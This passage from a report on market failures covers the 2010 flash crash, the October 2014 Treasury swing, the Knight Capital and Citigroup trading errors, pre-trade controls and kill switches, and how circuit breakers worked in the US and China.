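One attempt to measure that nervousness used order imbalance, the difference between trades started by buyers and trades started by sellers. One-sided trading worries market makers because it may reflect private information. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, calculated that a measure of imbalance was abnormally high for at least an hour before the crash, and argued that this drove market makers away. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that the same measure peaked after the crash rather than before, and that it mostly reflected volume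 and volatility. This finding makes the measure doubtful as a warning signal, although the shortage of buyers is well documented.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, find that the arbitrage link between the E-mini and SPY broke down shortly before the price collapsed. Many of the people who might have bought from the fund were in the stock market and could reach it only through arbitrage, so the fund was then selling only to the buyers in Chicago. This explains how a sale that the whole market might have absorbed could overwhelm one part of it. It also fits what happened to Accenture, where buyers and sellers were in different places. The finding adds to the large-seller explanation more than it competes with it, since the break would have mattered less if the fund had been selling less.

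In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them, in order to mislead other traders. On 6 May 2010, his program kept large offers to sell E-minis a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they were unlikely to trade. Prosecutors calculated that these offers made up 20 to 29% of all sell offers in the order book. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016.

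Sarao's orders probably made a fragile market somewhat worse, but they are unlikely to have caused the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he used the same method on many other days without any crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, also doubt that he caused it. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, say that the orders helped to trigger the crash because high-frequency programs reacted to them as if they were a real movement in the market. That is possible, since the orders made sellers look more numerous than they were.

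The fund's sale is the best candidate for a trigger because it was unusually large and came at the right time. It explains less of the depth of the fall, and it doesn't explain why Accenture traded for a cent while the E-mini was rising. The withdrawal of buyers and the broken links between markets explain both better.

### Cancelled trades and the end of placeholder quotes

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made at a price 60% or more away from the security's 2:40 p.m. price. The rule cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. An investor who had sold a $40 share for one cent got the share back, but an investor who had sold it for $17, a loss of 57.5%, did not.

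Cancelling trades can also cause losses for firms that keep trading in a falling market. Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 of those $40 shares at $15 and resells them a minute later at $25, for a gain of $10,000. The purchase is 62.5% below the earlier price, so the exchange cancels it. The resale is only 37.5% below, so it stands. The firm has now sold 1,000 shares that it does not own, and if it has to buy them at $40, it loses $15,000. Nobody knew the 60% threshold during the crash, so a firm could not be sure which of its trades would stand. Firms gave this as one of their reasons for stopping trading.

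In November 2010 the SEC banned placeholder quotes, so a market maker could no longer meet its obligation with an offer to buy at one cent. For most large shares, market makers had to keep their offers within 8% of the best price in the market during most of the day, with wider limits near the opening and close and for other shares. But the rule required offers to buy only a small number of shares, so heavy selling could still use up every offer. Regulators dealt with that danger separately, through price bands for individual shares and new market-wide halts.

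### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

Something similar happened in the market for US Treasury securities on 15 October 2014, though no one could identify a large seller. These securities are loans to the federal government, and they are among the easiest in the world to trade. Traders usually quote them by yield, the annual return to a buyer at the current price, which falls when the price rises. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2015) published the main source on that day, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*. It is a joint study by staff of five agencies with access to trading records from the two main electronic platforms for Treasury securities and from the futures exchange.

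At 8:30 a.m., official figures showed that retail sales excluding cars had fallen by 0.2% in September, while economists had expected a 0.2% rise. Based on the previous two years, a surprise of that size would have lowered the ten-year yield by about two basis points, but the yield fell by 11 in 25 minutes. Many funds that had bet on higher interest rates were closing those bets, which probably added to the fall.

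The strangest move came an hour later, with no news to explain it. The ten-year yield fell from 2.02% at 9:33:19 to 1.86% by 9:39:39, equivalent to a price rise of roughly 1.4%, and was back at 1.99% by 9:44:35. The yield's range for the whole day was 37 basis points. Only three days since 1998 had seen a wider range, and all three had major policy news.

Trading firms that used their own money and almost exclusively automated strategies accounted for 73.5% of trading in the ten-year note and 68.4% in its futures during the price rise. Ten of these firms did 94% of the group's trading in Treasury securities that day. As a group, they kept a narrow spread but offered much smaller amounts. The banks that deal in Treasuries instead moved their prices away from the market, and for short periods they offered almost nothing for sale. The amount on offer in the ten-year note fell to about a fifth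 of its usual level, while volume rose to between six and ten times the average.

As prices rose, some of the automated firms' programs sold to buyers, as market makers do, while others bought aggressively and pushed prices further up. Most of the aggressive purchases increased a firm's existing exposure, which suggests that the buyers were not just market makers replacing what they had sold. The firms' combined holdings hardly changed because the buying and selling roughly balanced.

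Trades between programs with the same owner reached 14.9% of volume in the ten-year note during the rise, compared with 5.6% on the comparison days, and accounted for close to a fifth of the excess of aggressive buying over aggressive selling. The study does not determine whether any of these trades were illegal, and notes that a firm running several programs at once can trade with itself by accident. Either way, they are a small example of an owner's programs competing with each other.

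Just before the rise began, a few firms cancelled a very large number of futures orders far from the current price. At the peak, the exchange was receiving about 40 messages per millisecond and took longer to process everyone's orders. Some trading programs adjust to such delays, so the cancellations could have affected firms that had no interest in those orders. There were two large purchases of futures within the first minute, for 3,000 and 2,100 contracts, but orders of that size were common on other days and did not usually move prices much.

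The U.S. Department of the Treasury found no single cause for the price swing on 15 October 2014. Its records did not cover dealers' direct trades with their customers, interest-rate swaps or options, so the cause may lie in one of those markets. Some traders suspected that dealers who had sold protection against large price movements had to buy Treasuries as prices rose, which would have pushed prices up further.

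Futures traders could see only the ten best price levels on each side of the order book. As the price of the thirty-year Treasury futures contract rose, some large sell offers that traders had placed earlier came within those ten levels and became visible. Prices began to fall at about that moment, although most of the offers never traded. Nobody paused the market, and the platforms for Treasury securities had no circuit breaker. A sharp price movement can therefore reverse without a pause, which is another reason for caution about crediting the five-second pause in 2010 with ending that crash. The comparison is loose, because the Treasury movement was smaller and trading continued at every price along the way.

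### What the owners controlled on each day

As far as the records show, firms kept the power to stop their own programs on both days, and many used it. In 2010 market makers' programs halted, and their staff decided whether to resume trading. In 2014 some firms turned off their automatic quotes and traded by hand or by telephone. The fund company could also have stopped its sale in 2010, but anyone watching its program had only a few minutes to see that the instructions it was correctly following were the problem.

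There is no sign that anyone wanted a crash in 2010. The fund sold many of its contracts at prices its own selling had helped to lower. Sarao made nearly $900,000 that day, according to prosecutors, but he wanted small movements that he could trade on. Nobody has identified a firm that planned the swing of 2014, though some firms must have profited from it, as somebody does from any large price movement.

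The two days differ in whether one owner could have prevented the result. If the fund's sale was a necessary trigger in 2010, a minimum price in its program, which is an ordinary control on a single agent, might have been enough. Once the fall was under way, a single firm could do much less. If investors want to sell 10,000 contracts, and nine of the ten market makers who would normally buy 1,000 each have stopped, the tenth would have to buy all 10,000 in a falling market. It would probably run out of money before it steadied the price. The best-supported remedy at that point was the pause in Chicago, which applied to every E-mini trader at once. New York's attempt to slow trading in individual shares covered only one exchange, and sellers traded elsewhere.

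In 2014 there was no obvious program to stop, and no rule intervened. A few firms did so much of the trading that prices might have moved differently without one of them, but the swing could as easily have been larger, because the same firms were supplying most of the offers.

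## Controls on a single firm's programs: Knight Capital and Citigroup

In the crashes of 2010 and 2014, most trading programs seem to have done what their owners told them to do. The brokerage firm Knight Capital in 2012 and the bank Citigroup in 2022 instead sent orders they had never meant to send. Neither firm's software resisted being stopped, but Knight needed about 45 minutes to stop it and Citigroup needed about 14.

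### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs, SMARS, split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller ones (child orders) and sent those to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the accident to a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using it in 2003 but never deleted it.

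Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it wrote new code to handle small investors' orders under a New York Stock Exchange scheme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work.

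When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same setting started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer stopped it. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

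### Knowing which program to stop

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. But the account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped the trading when the position passed it. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

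Knight's technicians looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. At one point they removed the new code, which had come into use that day, from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. There was a better clue in the 97 e-mails that an internal system had sent between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening, which mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

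Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the exchanges without knowing what was wrong. That would also have stopped the correct orders in a system that handled at least 1% of US share trading. Staff had no instructions on when to take such a step, and the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance. Disconnecting everything avoids the diagnosis needed to stop a single faulty program, but it makes a false alarm far more expensive for the firm. A firm can decide in advance how large an unexplained position must be before staff have to disconnect.

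### A $58 million sale that became $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's order. Two British regulators later investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order screen had one field for the sale's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, divided among 349 stocks.

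The trader checked a box that normally showed the order's value. Because a price feed was down, the system used a price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Most were *soft blocks*, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all with one click. The rest were *hard blocks*, which stopped part of the order regardless of what the trader did. A last window showed that the remaining order was worth $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

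| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading program rejected part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading program suspended part of it during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| Rest stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | About $25 billion |

The program was supposed to spread the sale over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled it. That was still 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The order probably caused the fall, given its timing and size, though the FCA says only that the two coincided. Citigroup lost $48 million.

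The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Its staff instead called other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market had fallen. A separate risk team's software hid nearly all the notices of suspended orders, and the team did not send an e-mail about the incident until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader found the mistake alone, after a risk screen showed that the desk had sold far more than planned.

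Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block to limit the total value of such orders since 2013, and the limit in 2022 was $4 billion. The London desk had no such block. If it had used the same limit, nothing would have reached the market. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, calls this the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

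### What each firm has to do

In the United States, the Market Access Rule of November 2010 covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires these firms to reject any order that would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. Each firm must keep the financial checks under its own control even when the orders come from a customer. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

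The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Five months earlier, Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The EU's rules are more detailed, and Britain kept them after it left the EU. The British text, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires a firm to test a trading algorithm away from the live market and set limits on its prices, order sizes and positions before using it. A designated person must approve each substantial update. Every year, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the firm's programs while they trade.

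The same regulation requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unfilled orders on every exchange. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Knight's staff could not do this in time. But a kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, which caused most of Knight's losses. It also cancels only one firm's orders, unlike the market-wide kill switches that some researchers propose for AI agents.

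These rules limit each firm's programs separately, but they are also market-level interventions because they bind every firm. A common legal minimum reduces the temptation to drop slow checks to gain speed, although firms still have a reason to make the required checks as fast as they can.

### A pre-trade check, step by step

Suppose that a customer asks a broker to buy 20,000 shares at around $20 each. The broker's program has already bought 18,000 of them. Because of a fault, it now tries to buy 5,000 more at $20.10, when only 2,000 are left to buy. Before the order reaches the exchange, the broker's system compares it with a series of limits, which are invented here:

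| Check | Limit | With this order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Program may trade this share | It may | Pass |
| Price | $19 to $21 | $20.10 | Pass |
| Number of shares | 10,000 | 5,000 | Pass |
| Value | $250,000 | $100,500 | Pass |
| Messages per second | 100 | 40 | Pass |
| Firm's total exposure | $50 million | $31 million | Pass |
| Total for the customer's order | 20,000 shares | 23,000 shares | Block |

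The order looks normal by itself, and the fault shows only in the running total. Without the last check, the broker's exposure limit would have stopped the program after about 190 more orders of this size. Knight had neither safeguard on SMARS. Most of its checks came before SMARS split up the customers' orders, so they covered the 212 ordinary customer orders but none of the millions of orders that SMARS then sent.

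In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, accordingly expects firms to limit both parent and child orders, and to add up the child orders as they go out, so that traders cannot get around a hard block by cutting an order into pieces. The guidance is not binding. It followed an EU-wide review prompted by the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, which were among those Citigroup sold. ESMA also recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as typing in the order's details again. This could help at a firm like Citigroup, because people soon learn to click past a warning that is usually wrong, and one Citigroup trader had said in 2020 that the warning window came up frequently because of faulty market data.

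Firms also have to choose sensible limits and keep them up to date. Citigroup's London desk allowed up to $2 billion for each stock in an order, and cut that limit to $250 million three days after the accident. Its trading program suspended sales of a stock if the price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it afterwards.

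ESMA's briefing also says that firms using machine learning or generative AI to decide what to trade should consider the full range of signals the model might produce when setting their limits. They should also watch for small adjustments that add up to a large, untested change in the model's behaviour.

Recent US proposals would change little about the checks themselves. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, which generally prevents trades at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. *A New Era for Equity Market Structure* (Washington, 2026) describes this as one of the most significant changes to US share trading in years. *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that the proposal also amends the Market Access Rule, but only to match the other changes. That rule mentions Rule 611 in an exemption for brokers that pass on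 orders for exchanges, so its limits on orders would presumably stay the same.

### Many permitted orders at once

Checks like these can stop a program that repeats itself or an order that is far too large, but they cannot detect many firms doing the same reasonable thing at once. Suppose 24 firms each sell $58 million of shares, the amount the Citigroup trader had intended to sell, within the same 15 minutes. Together they sell about $1.4 billion, as much as Citigroup sold by mistake. Each sale is intentional and well below the $100 million at which Citigroup's system warned about an order's total value, so no firm's staff would have a reason to use the kill switch.

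Some controls respond indirectly to what other firms are doing. Citigroup's program would have suspended sales of a stock after a 15% move, no matter who had caused it. Such a control limits how much a seller adds to a fall. But if buyers use the same kind of control, a sharp fall also makes them stop buying, as happened in 2010.

An exchange can add up the orders it receives, and a public authority can add them up across exchanges if it has the data. In the United States, those data come from the consolidated audit trail, a record of orders and trades used for surveillance. The record helps investigators work out what happened, but it does not block orders. Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool* describes a plan to scrap the audit trail in its present form and give the SEC direct oversight of trading across exchanges. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported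 a formal proposal to repeal the rule behind the audit trail and change how it is run and paid for.

### Have such errors become rarer?

Some evidence suggests that firms' controls have improved, but the regulators' reports do not count errors from year to year. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Their self-assessments were better than in a 2018 review. Some firms still tested their algorithms against too few market scenarios, and some compliance staff did not understand the controls well. The FCA required formal assurances of progress from two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Ten firms are a small sample, and sound controls are only indirect evidence of fewer accidents.

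The Prudential Regulation Authority lists four trading incidents at Citigroup between May 2018 and May 2022, a period in which it repeatedly told the firm that its controls were too weak. In May 2021 a program generated more than a million child orders for one stock, at about 600 a second, and the exchange noticed before Citigroup did. Citigroup had deliberately switched off some checks that another system was already performing, and a software bug had switched off the check for duplicate orders. In another system, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised the limit.

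However, the controls that worked in 2022 blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion order, and Citigroup lost roughly a tenth of what Knight had lost ten years earlier. Two accidents with different causes cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that layers of automatic limits can contain an error even when the people watching miss it.

### Would better controls at every firm be enough?

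Knight and Citigroup both support the view that most market accidents start inside a single firm, so better per-agent control would prevent them. The SEC found that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented Knight's accident, and the FCA found that one more hard block would have prevented Citigroup's. A minimum price in the mutual fund's selling program might have prevented even the 2010 crash.

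But no regulator's report on these cases sorts market accidents by cause, and the known cases are probably a biased sample. An error inside one firm leaves a clear trail in that firm's records, and a regulator can fine the firm. When many firms contribute to a price swing, investigators may never identify a cause, as happened with the swing of October 2014. Enforcement cases would therefore be mostly single-firm failures even if such failures made up only half of all accidents.

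Preventing the initial error also does not make the market better at absorbing a large sale. Two dozen firms could together have deliberately sold the same $1.4 billion that Citigroup sold by mistake, and a hard block would have stopped only Citigroup's sale.

Accidents are also only part of the cost. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that $5 billion a year is at stake in stock-trading races worldwide, and Knight's loss equals about five weeks of that. Order limits and kill switches don't reduce that amount, because the firms in those races intend every order they send.

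## Circuit breakers: when pausing the whole market helped and when it did harm

Order limits like those at Citigroup cannot stop a fall in which many firms each sell a reasonable amount. A circuit breaker can interrupt such a fall because it pauses trading for everybody once prices move beyond a set limit. The United States has one circuit breaker for individual shares and another for the whole stock market. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and withdrew it on the fourth day of trading.

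### Price bands for a single share

In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a share, but sellers went to other exchanges. Since 2013, US exchanges have used price bands that apply everywhere at once. Their joint rulebook, the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, forbids trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes of trading. The band usually extends 5% either way for large companies and some exchange-traded funds, and 10% for most smaller companies.

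Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $25.00, so it can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. Heavy selling uses up every offer to buy within the band, and a seller then offers 2,000 shares at $23.75. The share is now in a *limit state*. If buyers take all 2,000 shares within 15 seconds, or the seller withdraws them, trading continues. If any are left, the exchange that lists the company declares a five-minute pause, which stops trading in the share on every exchange. The listing exchange then collects orders and reopens the share at a single price, much like one round of a batch auction.

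Few limit states last that long. Over 90% end in less than five seconds, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the bands permanent. The bands also follow the price, so a share can slide from $25 to $23 over an hour without a pause. They stop only sudden falls, such as Accenture's in 2010, when some of its shares sold for a cent. If the bands had been in place then, with a reference price of $40, nobody could have sold Accenture shares for less than $38 on any exchange.

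A wide price band lets through trades at prices far from what a share is worth, while a narrow one pauses shares whose value has changed. Until February 2020, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, when prices move most. But narrowing them at 9:45 also caused problems, and over a fifth of all limit states and pauses came in the next five minutes. The SEC let the exchanges drop the wider morning bands, even though past data suggested that limit states in early trading could quadruple. The exchanges expected traders to adjust their offers to the new limits.

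The bands seem to work better than the simpler pauses they replaced. SEC economists found fewer extreme price movements that quickly reversed, though the result depended somewhat on the method. But another analysis found more pauses and more cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares, possibly because the system was then using poor reference prices for shares that had not yet traded that day. Fewer bad trades also mean fewer cancellations like those that put market makers at risk in 2010.

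### Halts for the whole market

The market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. Trading stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. If the index closed at 5,000 on Monday, the thresholds on Tuesday would be 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

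A central data system receives the index value every second from 9:30 a.m. and alerts the exchanges when the index crosses a threshold. The halt is automatic, so no official has to judge whether the market is panicking.

Exchanges arrived at these numbers by trial and error, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts. They introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had fallen 22.6% in one day. By 1997 the thresholds were falls of 350 and 550 points. On 27 October 1997 the Dow reached the lower threshold at 2:36 p.m., when it was down only 4.5%, and trading stopped until 3:06. The index then lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, reaching the higher threshold, and the exchanges closed for the day.

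SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low, since the Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and recovered without reaching the 10% threshold, so the exchanges lowered the thresholds to their present levels.

### Funds without a price on 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower amid fears about China's economy. An SEC staff study, whose main findings are reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that between 9:30 and 9:45 a.m. more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies traded at least 10% below Friday's close. It also found that SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, was down 7.8% by 9:35 and had regained its opening price by 9:40.

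Exchange-traded funds had particular difficulty. Each fund holds a basket of shares, and arbitrage keeps the fund's price close to the basket's value only while trading firms know what that value is. But the New York Stock Exchange opened trading partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies.

Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of two shares, both of which closed at $100 on Friday. On Monday, one opens at $90 and the other has not yet opened. The fund is worth $95 if the second share is still worth $100, $90 if it has also fallen to $90, and less if it has fallen further. A cautious firm might offer only $85 for the fund, which could then trade at that price although nobody thinks it is worth so little.

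Price bands paused trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews's *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of about three each, and that 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

Repeated pauses are a sign that reopening failed. After a pause, the listing exchange had to find a price at which buyers and sellers could trade, but its own rules limited how far that price could be from the last trade. On NYSE Arca, which lists many funds, the limit was only 1% for securities above $50, and the exchange later called its limits too narrow in a Federal Register notice (2015). If a fund worth $57 had last traded at $51 in the panic, the exchange could reopen it only between $50.49 and $51.51, where few people would sell. After ten minutes, other exchanges could resume trading without an auction,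 as NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* explains. The price could then jump towards $57 and set off another pause.

The ICI, which represents the fund industry, likewise argued that the pauses had worked but the reopenings had failed. It had an interest in blaming trading rules rather than funds. The rules do not explain everything, because the price of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung violently even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* attributes the pauses in funds to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of offers. In the first minutes of trading, the amount on offer near the best prices was more than 90% below normal for funds. The first pauses were therefore probably a result of the disorder, and the failed reopenings then prolonged it.

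The market-wide halt did not help either, because it was never triggered. The official index still used Friday's prices for New York shares that had not opened, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%. Based on the latest trades on all exchanges, the shares held by SPY had lost 8%. An up-to-date index would probably have triggered the halt, which could have given the New York Stock Exchange time to open its shares.

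Exchanges and the index's publisher fixed several of these faults. S&P Dow Jones Indices began to use prices from all exchanges. The main change to pauses, set out in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), is that no exchange may resume trading a share until the listing exchange has reopened it and new price bands are in place, unless a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening. If the reopening auction fails, the listing exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the range of permitted prices, repeating this until buy and sell orders can be matched.

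### China's four days in January 2016

After large stock market falls in 2015, China introduced a circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 major companies. A 5% move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. On 4 January 2016, the circuit breaker's first day, the index reached both thresholds, the second only seven minutes after trading resumed. Three days later, it reached both again within half an hour of the opening.

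The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening. Its spokesman said that the circuit breaker had not been the main reason for the slump, but that its negative effects had outweighed the positive ones (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). By then, share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December (Bank of Finland, BOFIT *Weekly Review 1/2016*, 2016).

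China had chosen almost the same thresholds that failed in the United States in 1997:

| | US, October 1997 | China, January 2016 | US, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First threshold** | 4.5% | 5% | 7% |
| **Length of first halt** | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| **Second threshold** | About 7% | 7% | 13% |
| **Effect of second threshold** | Closed for the day | Closed for the day | Another 15 minutes |
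| **Time from reopening to second threshold** | 24 minutes | 7 minutes (4 January) | Never reached |

China paused trading after the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. An analyst quoted in SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* expected investors to rush to sell between the two thresholds, before they were locked in until the next day. Buyers were also scarce because anyone who bought a share had to keep it until the following day, and an individual share's price could move by no more than 10% a day. These rules and the earlier falls in 2015 make it hard to say how much damage the thresholds did by themselves.

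### The magnet effect

Investors' fear of being locked in by a trading halt can push prices towards the threshold that triggers it, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even if every investor is rational and nobody panics.

Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how much a stock will eventually pay. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of the stock than they could otherwise afford. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by wealth:

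price = w · optimists' valuation + (1 − w) · pessimists' valuation,

where w is the optimists' share of all wealth. With a circuit breaker, the market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to a set fraction of its starting level.

An optimist who has borrowed money can normally sell some stock when bad news arrives and repay part of the loan. This is impossible while the market is closed, so the optimist may end up unable to repay. Optimists therefore want to clear their debts before the market closes, which means selling to pessimists, who will buy only at their own, lower valuation. When the market closes, the pessimists' valuation alone sets the price, no matter how little of the wealth they own.

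Here is an example with invented numbers. A stock starts at $100, and the market closes if the price falls to $93. After some bad news, optimists think the stock is worth $98 and pessimists think it is worth $93. If the optimists have 90% of the wealth, the price without a circuit breaker would be $97.50, a fall of 2.5%. With the circuit breaker, the optimists sell to pay off their loans, the price drops 7% to $93, and the market closes.

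The effect is smaller if pessimists have more of the wealth. If they had half, the price without a circuit breaker would have been $95.50, so the early selling would lower it by $2.50 instead of $4.50. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) call this surprising, since one might expect a circuit breaker to do more harm in a market full of pessimists. They also warn regulators against setting thresholds from old price data, because falls of 5% may have been rare before a circuit breaker existed but become more common once there is one at 5%.

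The model has few of the features that would make a halt useful. Its investors don't send mistaken orders or have private information, and its prices don't collapse for lack of offers. Its halt also lasts until the end of the day, so it resembles China's 7% rule or the US 20% rule much more than a 15-minute pause. Chen and colleagues present the model as a way to measure the harm from halts, to which others can add the benefits.

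They also tested its predictions on E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020, by measuring how far the market was from the next threshold at each moment. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an MIT business school article by Vereckey, summarises the results. As the market got closer to a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp downward movements became more likely. Volatility rose faster near the threshold. The model predicts this, but markets also tend to be turbulent on days of large falls for other reasons, so the pattern is only suggestive.

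The Chinese evidence is mixed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to news and increased volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that rose to their own daily price limit during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of that limit was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the market-wide threshold. Researchers using intraday data disagree about whether the market-wide circuit breaker itself had a magnet effect.

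### Four halts in March 2020

The US market reached the 7% threshold four times in ten days as the coronavirus spread. The MWCB Working Group gives the exact times:

| March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9** | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| **12** | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| **16** | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| **18** | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

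On each day the index fell further after the halt, but its total fall stayed below 13%. All the shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end, a clear improvement on the confused reopenings of 2015.

The working group, made up of exchanges and six large investment and trading firms, saw no magnet effect. It noted that the index fell 6.1% on 11 March and then rose again without reaching 7%. The S&P 500 also stopped short of 7% on 4 April 2025, when it closed about 6% lower after the US announced new tariffs. These near misses are evidence against a strong magnet effect, but they cannot rule out a weak one.

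The halts are poor evidence for or against a magnet effect, because three of them came within six minutes of the opening, and the one on 16 March came after only one second of trading. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of a rush to sell. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. Investors expected to be locked in for only 15 minutes, so the magnet effect should have been much weaker than in China.

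### What happens after trading resumes

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the March 2020 halts appeared to reduce volatility without doing harm. According to its summary, volatility after the halts was close to its level in January, before the turmoil. In its more detailed analysis, this was true only of exchange-traded funds, while shares settled at the higher level typical of other days that spring. Volatility also usually falls during the first half hour of the trading day, so some of the improvement would have come without a halt.

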